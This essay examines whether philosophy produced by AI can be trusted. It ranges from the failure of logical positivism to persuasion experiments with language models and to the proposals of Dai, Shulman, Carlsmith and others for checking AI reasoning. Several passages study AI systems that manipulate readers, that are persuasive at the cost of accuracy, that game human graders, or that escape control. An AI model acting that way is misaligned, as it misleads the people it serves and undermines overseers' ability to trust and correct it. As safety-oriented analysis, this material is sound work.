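We can apply several of these tests to logical positivism, a real philosophy with very able defenders. It developed in the 1920s in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists that included Moritz Schlick, Rudolf Carnap and Otto Neurath. Their central idea was the verifiability principle, which Passmore (1967), in *Logical Positivism*, gives as the claim that the meaning of a proposition is the method of verifying it. No possible experience could verify "The Absolute is beyond time", so the positivists held that this sentence is meaningless, neither true nor false. They said the same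 about the claim that a world exists independent of our experience, and about its denial.

This made the positivists hard to argue with. By their account, an opponent who defended a metaphysical claim was defending something meaningless. When critics protested that such claims had some other kind of meaning, the positivists asked what it was and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, typically got no convincing answer.

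The obvious objection to the verification principle was that no experience could verify it, so it seems to be meaningless by its own standard. The positivists replied that it was a proposal about which sentences to accept as meaningful, and proposals are not true or false. Passmore calls this an uneasy conclusion, because a metaphysician could then escape the charge of meaninglessness simply by declining the proposal. The objection made the positivists much less ambitious, but they did not give up. Carnap later defended the principle as a useful sharpening of the everyday idea of meaning.

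The positivists were more worried that their strict principle made every scientific law meaningless, since a law covers every place and time and no set of experiences can conclusively verify it. They believed in physics at least as firmly as Moore believed in his hands. Schlick tried to save both the principle and physics by treating laws as rules for inferring one particular statement from another. Neurath and Carnap objected that scientists try to falsify laws, which would be impossible if laws were rules.

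By about 1931, a year or so after the strict principle reached the Circle, some members had concluded that it was inadequate. In the mid-1930s, Carnap officially settled for requiring only that evidence could count for or against a statement. This allowed the laws to count as meaningful again, but it also allowed too much else. Anyone who sees rain can confirm the sentence "Either it is raining or the Absolute is not perfect", so talk of the Absolute counted as meaningful again too. Attempts to repair the criterion continued for two decades. In 1950 Carl Hempel, an ally of the Circle, conceded that it was useless to keep looking for a criterion that depended on what observation statements a claim implies, and the next year he also gave up on translating claims into a purely observational language. Carnap published another, highly technical version in 1956. By the early 1960s, most philosophers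 had stopped discussing the question.

Supporters of the original principle recognised almost at once that it was wrong, because it had the absurd consequence that scientific laws are meaningless. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the most telling criticisms came from within the Circle or from sympathisers. These critics had the skill to derive the consequence and cared enough about science to object to it. A defender who cared less about science could have accepted the consequence and kept the principle.

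It is less clear whether anyone refuted the wider programme, since nobody proved that a good criterion of meaning was impossible. Creath (1995), in *Are Dinosaurs Extinct?*, considers three dates given for the movement's death. The most popular is 1951, when W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of the facts. The others are 1962, when Thomas Kuhn published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and 1969, when a conference treated the movement as a fixed set of doctrines to accept or reject. Creath doubts that Quine had convinced philosophers, because his argument, if it worked, would have worked equally well against the idea of necessity, and they enthusiastically took up the logic of necessity in the 1960s and 1970s. He argues that the movement survived in the philosophers who supposedly ended it, much as dinosaurs survive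 as birds, because Quine kept so many of Carnap's views.

Passmore called logical positivism "dead, or as dead as a philosophical movement ever becomes". Its strict verification principle is about as close to refuted as philosophy gets, because it wrongly implies that scientific laws are meaningless. Philosophers abandoned the rest of positivism partly for good reasons and partly because they had lost interest. This took about thirty years, even though many of the best philosophers alive were working on it and the error was a typically human one.

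### Where a belief comes from

One can also ignore a philosophy's content and ask whether its source would have produced it even if it were false. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked this about himself. He had studied at Oxford around 1960 and accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. He noticed that his contemporaries who had studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, mostly rejected it. Cohen's reasons seemed good to him, but he suspected that if he had gone to Harvard, he would have rejected the distinction for reasons that seemed just as good.

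This shows that Cohen's belief is poor evidence for itself, though Oxford may still have been right. The test is also easy to overuse, because everybody learned their philosophy somewhere. And for many philosophical claims the question is unclear. It is hard to say, for example, what the world would have been like if torturing people for fun weren't wrong, or what Cohen's teachers would have said then.

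The question is in one respect easier with an AI. Cohen could not repeat his degree at Harvard, but developers can train a second model on different material or reward it for different answers. If the philosophy changes with the training and the arguments remain just as good, the arguments probably did not produce the philosophy.

Agreement among independent thinkers is evidence in a philosophy's favour. Newton and Leibniz each worked out calculus, so it is unlikely that either was just following a quirk of his own thinking. But thinkers who never met can still make the same error for the same reason. Astronomers in many ancient civilisations concluded that the earth stands still because none of them could feel it move. Whether several AIs would count as independent depends on how much of their training they share.

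### A reader whom anyone can convince

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first published in 2013, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct to Alexander, but so did the rebuttals when he read them. The same happened with the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

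Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive, and their theories contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and that he should believe the professors and stop weighing such arguments himself. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true.

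Suppose that a reader gives a radical philosophical system a 5% chance of being true before hearing the case for it. A skilled advocate can argue convincingly for a true system 90% of the time and for a false one 10% of the time. If the case convinces the reader, the chance that the system is true becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

Now let the advocate be good enough to argue convincingly for a false system 80% of the time:

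(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

The reader may feel equally convinced in both cases. With the better advocate, a failure to convince is more informative than a success, since failure lowers the chance from 5% to about 2.6%.

Alexander's cranks suggest a way for readers to estimate how often they fall for false systems. If five incompatible theories have each convinced someone, at least four of those theories are false. An AI could write its best case for each of several rival philosophies in an afternoon, and a reader could count how many were convincing.

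Alexander reserves this attitude for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He also says that he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, which is more than the calculation supports. The calculation leaves the probability near 5%, and a 5% chance that people are treating billions of animals or machines very badly is worth some attention.

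His solution of deferring to the experts works only when they mostly agree. Archaeologists broadly agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but experts are divided on free will and the moral standing of AI.

### How persuasive the models are

Recent experiments suggest that the second calculation is closer to the truth for AI than the first. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who stood to earn money argued for a particular answer. The model was more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong. People gave the model's answer nearly 90% of the time when it was right and a little under half the time when it was wrong. At those rates, being convinced by the model should raise the probability of its answer being right from 5% to only about 9%.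 Even 9% is too high, because some of the people who gave the right answer would have done so anyway.

Thomas Costello and colleagues tested something closer to a system of belief in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). More than 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. A second conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

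The training and instructions that make AI models more persuasive also seem to make them less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports this tendency in experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, but when the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

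A possible remedy is to require accuracy. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became far less able to promote conspiracy theories. This may not work as well against false philosophies, because conspiracy theories usually depend on false facts and a false philosophy may not. For example, someone can argue that only creatures with language have interests without misstating any fact about dogs or infants. These experiments also used models that are now old, on quizzes and politics, and nobody has measured how often a current model can persuade a careful reader of a false philosophy.

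### Rejecting a philosophy by its author

If readers cannot rely on their own sense of being convinced by an argument, they might pay more attention to who wrote it. Schwitzgebel, who in 2023 looked forward to strange AI philosophers, argued in 2026 that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. His reasoning, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, is that a paper offers evidence for a view, and readers with limited time and expertise also need evidence about how good that evidence is. Readers have a reason to take a paper's words seriously when an expert human chose them, and he holds that this would be so even if an AI had produced exactly the same text. He adds that a human who only approves an AI's draft is no substitute for an author, because it is easy to accept an approximate word that one would never have chosen.

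This fits the calculation well. If human experts produce convincing nonsense less often than AIs do, a reader should give different weight to identical texts from the two sources. But this conclusion depends on Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts "think differently and better" than language models, and the "better" part could stop being true.

Readers of *Daily Nous* raised other difficulties. Dale Miller accepted the argument for a manuscript found on the internet, but thought that once a leading journal has reviewed and published a paper, it hardly matters who wrote it. That makes the argument an awkward basis for a journal's own policy. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that nobody can verify human authorship, so a rule requiring it would depend on pledges of honesty and editors' intuition. Another commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human made sense, but had no way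 to know whether the effort of working through one by Claude would be worthwhile.

Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kris Rhodes answered that the real question was whether to read something that a computer merely claims is a proof. Soon afterwards, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, so nobody had to trust the author. Patrick Lin had already objected that philosophy has no such procedure, and that AI users could flood a discussion with more arguments than anyone can answer. Braham replied that some philosophical results can be checked, such as a proof that a position collapses into the one it was meant to avoid. He is right that such results can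 be checked, but they seldom settle whether the position is true.

The philosopher Dan Kaufman gives a different reason for caring about the author. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, he argues that philosophy will never accumulate a "pile of truths" and resembles literature, in which the writer's voice and history matter. If so, an AI's philosophy could be worthless without being false. One reader replied that philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms, and that such questions stop counting as philosophy once somebody answers them. This makes the remaining questions look more hopeless than they are.

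### Truths that looked wrong

All these forms of caution also lead people to reject some surprising truths. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on fifty unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take an expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of these were first marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, until it emerged that the model had found errors in those solutions.

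Experts can also be wrong together. For decades, computer scientists looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The time needed grows as a power of the table's size, and they had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the AI-generated proof that it is exactly 2.25. An expert who was 90% sure of 2 could have replied as Moore did, that the proof must contain a mistake somewhere, which would have been a sensible first reaction but wrong. Outside researchers re-proved the faster method, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

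A reader who wrongly rejects a philosophical argument because its conclusion seems false might never find out. Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, since it harmed nobody. He did not publish it, and it first appeared in full in 1978. Almost everyone he knew would have been surer that the conclusion was monstrous than that his premises were true, so they could have rejected his argument as easily as Moore rejected scepticism about whether he had hands.

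In the second calculation, 50 of 1,000 radical systems are true, and the advocate argues convincingly for 45 of those and for 760 of the false ones. A reader who rejects every convincing case avoids 760 errors and loses 45 truths. That may well be a good policy when the alternative is to rebuild a society around whichever system was argued for most recently. It is a worse policy if rejecting a system also means refusing to study it, because a reader who only declines to act on it for now can return to it when someone devises a better test.

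## Whether AI philosophy can be trusted before its method is understood

A better test for philosophies would probably have to come from a better understanding of philosophy itself. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what makes its reasoning good. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks it is enormously risky to go through the transition to advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or finding another way to make AIs reach correct philosophical conclusions by themselves. In a 2026 interview for Forethought, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of the best AIs must lag dangerously behind their skill in code, mathematics and science. Others expect skill in those subjects to carry over to philosophy, or think people can leave most of the hard questions until later.

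### A slow method that nobody understands

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no established method for answering them. It seems to make a little progress on almost any question, but very slowly. Dai doubts that one person could become justifiably confident about many philosophical problems in a lifetime, and humanity has worked on some of them for thousands of years without a final answer.

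Philosophy is slow, so people have had more success using it to find faster methods than to solve individual problems. For example, they stopped arguing about why each thing in nature behaves as it does and worked out how to test explanations. Philosophers of mathematics similarly developed formal logic. Dai would like people to understand "doing philosophy" at least as well as they now understand "doing math" or "doing science".

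For science, he has a fairly definite idea of what such an understanding looks like. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls that around the age of twenty he thought probability theory and the "universal prior" an elegant solution to the philosophy of science. The universal prior starts from every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, and gives a program n bits long a weight of

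2⁻ⁿ

A program ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The next observation is predicted by a weighted vote among all the programs that fit the observations so far. No computer can fully carry this out, and Dai soon ran into puzzles it leaves open, such as how to reason about copies of oneself. But people can compare a scientist's habits with it, and nobody has written down anything similar for philosophy.

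Without such a standard, people can't tell when they have finished. Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary program prints its answer and stops, but Schmidhuber's machine may go back and change what it has printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the last version is correct, but it gives no signal that it has made its last change. Similarly, for much of the twentieth century, the standard definition of knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases like that of the stopped clock, and philosophers have been revising the definition ever since.

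Dai sees two obstacles to copying this machine by training a network on its output. Some of a philosopher's thinking is never written down, and until people understand how philosophy works, they cannot tell whether the copy would reach the same answers as the original.

Dai splits philosophical reasoning into three parts. Philosophers come up with arguments, judge them, and are changed by them, which affects how they come up with and judge later ones. A student who first hears about the stopped clock rejects one definition of knowledge, but she may also become warier of neat definitions in general, and her essay leaves out that change. Dai thinks a network might learn to imitate the judging. Developers could then have a computer search for the arguments the network rates highest, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts would be safe, especially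 in the long run.

Dai wrote this before the current language models, which can produce thousands of arguments and revise their conclusions during a long chain of reasoning. So models now have at least some form of the parts he thought hardest to imitate. But he could fairly ask how anyone knows that a model revises its conclusions for the reasons a good philosopher would.

### Six fingers and bad arguments

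Dai found a simpler way to explain his worry in January 2024, while playing with an image generator. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he asks why such programs were so bad at hands when they were good at nearly everything else. Hands take many poses, other objects often hide part of them, and they are small and blurred in most photographs. Philosophy has similar problems as training material. Good examples are scarce and make up a tiny share of all text, and much unhelpful writing is also called philosophy.

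Image generators' trouble with hands was never going to last, though, because people understand the anatomy of hands, anyone can take more photographs of them, and even a child can spot a sixth finger. Dai argues that philosophy has none of these advantages. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as his comparison would suggest, but that improvement is not evidence about whether AI will get better at philosophy.

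Users at the time found that they could add "hands" to the list of things to leave out of a picture. The program then drew fewer hands and drew them better, perhaps because it kept to the poses it already drew well. An AI could similarly appear to improve at philosophy. If graders penalise its clumsy arguments, it may learn to stay close to positions that philosophers have already worked out. The graders will then see fewer blunders, even if the AI handles new questions no better than before.

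Dai's main fear is that AIs will seem to get better at philosophy without really doing so. He wrote that almost nobody trusted AIs to do philosophy in early 2024, so their incompetence did little harm. If they appeared to improve, many more people would trust them, and it could be hard to change those people's minds.

Readers can end up worse off even when an AI gets better at philosophy. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 philosophical conclusions are true, and 30 look right to a careful reader, including all the true ones. A reader who accepts whatever looks right will accept 10 false conclusions. A newer model gets 30 out of 100 right, but it argues so well that 90 look right, including all 30 true ones. The same reader now accepts 60 false conclusions.

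Dai thinks that AI might set philosophy back in absolute terms, because training an AI takes either a great deal of data or quick, inexpensive feedback, and philosophy has neither. Developers can, however, easily find out what convinces people. He points to reports of chatbots that persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. He has also suggested a rough idea for a remedy. Developers could train a copy of a model purely to persuade, see how its weights had changed, and use the difference to make the original rely less on persuasion that isn't valid reasoning. This assumes that such persuasion can be cleanly separated from valid reasoning, which is doubtful, since a vivid example can make an argument both more persuasive and easier to assess.

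More arguments may not help either. Dai describes a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, counterarguments, replies to those, and so on. If every argument has three replies worth considering, a tree ten rounds deep contains about 89,000 arguments, and one twenty rounds deep about five billion. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore to answer a given question. Philosophers who have read the same part of it often disagree about the conclusion, and they rely heavily on judgement to choose which branches to follow. AIs could extend the tree quickly, but if their judgement is poor they will extend the wrong branches, and people will have more to read than they can manage. Many will then be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions too.

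Dai acknowledges that AI could conceivably speed up philosophy even more than science, because philosophers, unlike scientists, mostly don't have to wait for experiments. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point more enthusiastically. But faster philosophy is only good if the AIs are getting closer to the truth.

### A proof that nobody has to read

In mathematics, people can trust a result without trusting whoever produced it. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude came to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. But a small program at the core of Lean can check that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof without anyone reading it through. This works even if an AI thinks about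 prime numbers in a way no person would, because Lean checks only whether each step obeys the rules.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, so mathematicians only have to read the statement and its definitions themselves, to make sure that it really is the Riemann hypothesis. These take up a few pages at most, and mathematicians agree on whether they are right.

Computers can help check the logic of a philosophical argument, but most of the difficulty in philosophy is in deciding whether to believe the premises. In 2013 the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used theorem-proving software to examine an argument for the existence of God by the logician Kurt Gödel. They confirmed that the conclusion follows from a slightly corrected version of Gödel's axioms. The software also found that his original axioms contradict each other, which nobody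 had noticed in more than forty years. But one of the axioms is that necessary existence is a "positive" property. Software can't determine whether we should believe that, and few atheists changed their minds because of the result.

The contrast between mathematics and philosophy is central to Dai's argument. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* notes that a proof can settle any debate in mathematics, perhaps after a couple of rounds of finding and repairing flaws, whereas no fixed number of rounds may be enough for philosophy. Mathematics was not always in this position. Lean exists because Frege and his successors worked out, over several decades, exactly what a proof is, so people understood the method before they had to rely on a machine to apply it.

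### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a way to get trustworthy philosophy out of AIs without first understanding their method. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One AI might give intuitions a lot of weight, while another might favor simple theories over a close fit with the data. The developers would test the AIs in checkable subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers about philosophy. They would either believe the answers or combine the views of several top performers to limit the influence of any single AI's quirks.

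Suppose that a constitution has ten settings, each with two options, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible constitutions. If six of the settings affect answers in checkable subjects, tests can show which options are best for those six. The other four don't affect any test result, so an error in them could go undetected, and 2⁴ = 16 constitutions would have equally good records. One of the four might be whether to give up a simple moral principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about pigs. The 16 constitutions could therefore recommend up to 16 different moralities.

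That disagreement would at least be visible, but a shared false assumption can go undetected if none of the settings the developers chose to vary affects it. Suppose all 1,024 AIs have picked up from their training the false belief that only creatures with language have interests, and no setting changes it. No forecast or proof depends on this belief, so the tests can't detect it, and the winners all agree on it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AIs most where different approaches converge, which here would mean trusting them about this false belief.

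A rule could also win because it works well in subjects where answers can be checked, and then cause errors in philosophy. Forecasters generally do better if they distrust beliefs they have strong feelings about, such as the belief that their own football team will win. An AI that discounted every emotional conviction might well come first in forecasting. But in ethics, the same rule would lead it to dismiss people's conviction that a howling dog is in pain.

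Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning in philosophy may differ from good reasoning in other fields, and that a moral thinker may need the right intuitions to start with, but argues that if AIs with superb methods in every other field can't do philosophy, it is hard to see how people could ever be assured of getting the right answers. One reader objected, in the comments published by Forethought, that if the subjects differ, people can try to work out how and make allowances, so they don't have to choose between trusting the AIs that do best in other fields and giving up. Bentham's Bulldog then agreed to add a further test, which requires the AIs to give the right answers to philosophical questions that people are already confident about.

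This would be a considerable improvement. An AI that denies that newborn babies have interests would fail. But the proposal wouldn't help with an error that shows up only in cases nobody is confident about, such as those involving minds nobody has built yet. The reader also pointed out that somebody has to decide which philosophical answers count as right, and suggested asking whether the AIs' basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That is a sensible question, but it belongs to metaphilosophy, which Shulman's plan was supposed to let people skip.

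### Does skill carry over?

Dai and Shulman debated this online in 2023. Dai worried about a powerful civilisation that depends on human judgement, because people respond to many things in crazy ways and training on human approval would push AIs to exploit that. Shulman replied that AIs with the right aims would make the processes that correct errors in science and prediction markets far easier to carry out. AIs could cross-examine one another, check answers for consistency and test their methods on questions with known answers, in every subject at once, including philosophy. He expected strong convergence as a result.

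Dai answered that he hadn't seen these ideas in enough detail to judge them, and that most new ideas in philosophy and AI safety don't work out. People also understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and the two don't look very similar on the surface. He thought it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both.

Another participant asked whether people who are good at science are so different from people who are good at philosophy. Dai is good at philosophy, programming and cryptography, so perhaps intelligence and careful thinking explain his ability in all three. Dai replied that cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful to survive in their field, but most are not particularly good philosophers. He suspected that good philosophy also takes good philosophical intuitions, but he couldn't say much about what those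 are.

Neither side has strong evidence. Most cryptographers have never seriously tried to do philosophy, and the claim that they are bad at it is Dai's own judgement. The seventeenth century offers a slightly better comparison, because several of its greatest mathematicians were also philosophers, and some of them gave brilliant answers to the question of what the world is made of. But René Descartes held that mind and matter are two fundamentally different kinds of thing, while Gottfried Leibniz concluded that everything consists of countless simple, mind-like things. Their mathematical skill evidently carried over to philosophy, since people still study both systems, but at most one of them is true. A superintelligent AI would be much further ahead of Descartes than he was of his neighbours, so the comparison can't settle what would happen with AI.

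The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophy's methods are less exceptional than most people think and not fundamentally different from those of other sciences. If he is right, Shulman's plan has a better chance. A reader who commented at Forethought goes further and doubts that philosophical knowledge comes from pure thought at all. People believe that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the edge of the observable universe, although nobody can check, because well-tested physics gives no reason to think the edge is special. The reader thinks ethics works the same way. This reasoning works for stars, but it is hard to name observations that could similarly support a claim about which creatures have interests.

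Bentham's Bulldog also expects superintelligent AIs to be free of standard human biases, such as the tendency to ignore how many victims a disaster has. This seems likely, and it would be an advantage. It is a reason to expect fewer errors of familiar kinds, but it has no bearing on whether AIs will make new kinds of errors.

A reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* had made a proposal related to the convergence that Shulman expected. People could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with each other and with careful human thinkers, and become more confident if the models kept agreeing. Models would count as agreeing if each gave answers that the others rated acceptable and not disastrous, even if the answers differed. Dai objected that people could easily miss an error they did not know to test for. All the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical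 problems, and nobody would find out because nobody has yet realised that those problems exist.

### A ladder of graders

In Bentham's Bulldog's own proposal, human philosophers grade AIs on their skill in philosophy, and developers adjust the AIs until they are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders judge the quality of the reasoning and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, still counts as a sign of bad reasoning.

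This only works if a grader can recognise philosophy better than any the grader could produce. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people plainly can, since it is easier to see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good than to write philosophy as good as his. A reader at Forethought found this far from obvious.

In some fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It took 197 years to find a counterexample to Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, but a pupil can confirm it with a calculator. To be certain that a chess move is the best one available, however, a player has to consider the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, which is as much work as finding the best move. If Dai is right that philosophy may need an unlimited number of rounds of argument, it resembles chess more than arithmetic. People can still recognise a strong chess player by watching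 who wins. Parfit's readers had no such result to go by, only the opinions other philosophers had formed over decades, and many of those philosophers think that his main conclusions are false.

Errors can enter the ladder at any stage. If each generation has a 95% chance of grading the next without letting in a serious new flaw, the chance of ten clean steps in a row is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Developers could guard against flaws of this sort by building several ladders and comparing the results, since the same accident is unlikely to happen on all of them. But a false assumption that the human graders share enters every ladder at the bottom. The graders don't notice it, so they give full marks to AIs that share it, and those AIs then teach it to their successors.

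The rule about flat-Earth conclusions makes this worse. In 1785, philosophy graders would have treated Bentham's defence of sex between men much like a flat-Earth conclusion, and they would have marked down an AI that argued as he did, however well it reasoned. Without any such rule, though, the ladder could reward a skilful defence of any conclusion. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, Bentham's Bulldog and Moorhouse discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that look weird to people could lock in something mediocre. Moorhouse also doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the ladder requires.

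Bentham's Bulldog raises a further problem, that a perfect follower of Kant may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than a perfect utilitarian. If so, different ladders could end in different places, and not necessarily at the truth. The essay's answer is that people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true, and that morality may be similar. It may be, but biologists could check their ideas against physical evidence such as fossils and finches.

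Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at only about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but thinks AIs will likely at least come closer to those answers than people do. One argument for this is that evolution selected people for having descendants, not for doing philosophy, and they still came to know some philosophical truths. Developers can aim at philosophical ability much more directly. That seems a fair reason for hope, provided developers can tell whether they have succeeded.

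### Only the next few steps

Carlsmith agrees with Dai that a good future probably depends on getting many philosophical questions right. But he denies that people need to answer them now, or even to know what method they will eventually use. He says they only have to take the next few steps well, and that this has always been humanity's situation.

He suggests that developers first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, for instance by escaping human control or lying about their motives. People can see that such behaviour is wrong without a sophisticated theory. They can then use these AIs to find out how to build others whose philosophy they could trust on subtler matters, such as how to govern the settlement of space. If a well-behaved AI is unsure about a philosophical question in the meantime, it can often just ask. Its concepts don't have to be perfect either. An AI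 that merely avoids dishonesty while it does its job will meet fewer strange borderline cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible in everything.

The history of mathematics supports Carlsmith up to a point. Newton and Leibniz could not satisfactorily explain why calculus worked. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley mocked its infinitely small quantities as "ghosts of departed quantities", and his criticism was largely fair. Scientists went on using calculus with enormous success, and mathematicians gave it rigorous foundations in the following century. Along the way they made mistakes that a better understanding would have prevented. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that the sum of infinitely many continuous functions, if it exists, is always continuous. Five years later, Niels Henrik Abel gave a counterexample. So people did well to trust calculus before they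 understood it, but they could do so because it kept predicting the positions of planets and because a single example was enough to expose Cauchy's error.

Carlsmith makes one important exception, for manipulation. He thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and he thinks people don't understand very well what manipulation is. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric counts only in some cases. The question of what counts can't wait for better AIs, because even the AIs that help with the research will be able to manipulate the researchers.

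Suppose a researcher asks an AI to explain a theory about which creatures have interests, so that she can judge the AI's reasoning. The AI can predict that she will accept the theory if the explanation starts with a story about an injured animal, and reject it if the explanation starts with definitions. Every sentence is true in both versions, and the AI has to choose some opening. Whichever it chooses, it has already decided what counts as a fair way to influence her, and her verdict on its philosophy depends on that decision. Manipulation is therefore a large exception to Carlsmith's plan to leave the hard questions for people to work on later with AI help, because they can only do that if the AIs already get manipulation right.

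Dai replied in January 2026, soon after the essay came out. His most pressing objection was that if AIs turn out to be better than people at most things but worse at philosophy, or subtly distorted in how they do it, it may by then be too late to stop. He also thought that human grades are not a safe guide when an AI much more capable than the graders is trying to earn them, and that an AI might look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy.

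He later noticed that there could be a way out if the AIs themselves realised that they are bad at philosophy, understood what follows from that, and helped to bring about a pause. He expects AIs to lack this judgement by default as well, but thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical ability. People sometimes have such judgement about an ability they lack, as when someone with no ear for music knows this and lets others choose the piano.

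Much of this disagreement depends on how much time people will have. If AIs that are safe but mediocre at philosophy leave people a century in which to improve them, Carlsmith's order of work looks very reasonable. If governments have to decide within months how many votes a million copies of one mind should have, they will have to use whatever philosophy the AIs of the day can offer. Dai proposes pausing AI development now to work on these problems, and he argues that an early pause would also make later ones easier to arrange.

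### If there is no correct method

So far, everyone has assumed that there is a right way to do philosophy for people or AIs to find. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubts this, suggesting that people may just make things up based on their upbringing and surroundings, and that there may be no more a correct philosophical method than there are correct preferences. Some methods could still be better than others for particular purposes. Similarly, some procedures for training neural networks work much better than others on the problems people care about, although nobody expects one to be best for every network.

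The same commenter thinks that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong unless something in the world keeps correcting them, and claims to have learned more about confusing questions from founding a company than from reading and thinking. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way. The commenter mentioned practical decisions and a better understanding of their own values, and compared philosophers who want to understand the human condition to physicists, who have to build huge particle accelerators to get a little evidence. Running a company can show that a belief about people is naive, but the company can do well even if its founder is wrong about free will.

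Dai agreed that there may be no correct method and wished that more people would study the possibility. That would change the purpose of the various plans. If there is no true morality, success at forecasting could not lead Shulman's AIs to it. The ladder might still produce a philosophy that its initial graders endorse, but then it would matter a great deal who those graders were.

Another commenter concluded that people would still need to worry about metaphilosophy if there were no right method. A sufficiently intelligent AI may discover a right method without help, but if there isn't one, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand philosophy over to something smarter than they are.

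Philosophers would not easily agree on whether an AI does philosophy well. Most academic philosophers in the English-speaking world belong to the analytic tradition, which prizes explicit arguments and precise definitions. A reader of *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* asked what would happen if developers trained an AI to do exquisite philosophy and it wrote like Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher whom many analytic philosophers consider nearly unreadable. Analytic philosophers would call the result bad philosophy. Followers of Derrida's tradition say the same about analytic writing, and each side judges success by its own standard. The reader added that ChatGPT already seemed quite analytic by default, which friends from the other tradition disliked.

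In his reply to Carlsmith, Dai points out that philosophers disagree so much, even within the analytic tradition, that a large part of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers seem to face a choice between imposing their own tradition on everyone else and building AIs that reproduce the whole range of human philosophies, errors included. Dai finds neither acceptable and would prefer to work out what the different traditions are actually doing, probably by analytic methods, before deciding. If nobody manages that before AI becomes very powerful, he expects developers to choose the training material according to their own taste in philosophy, leaving everyone else to hope they chose well.

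## Whether AI critics can find flaws in philosophical arguments

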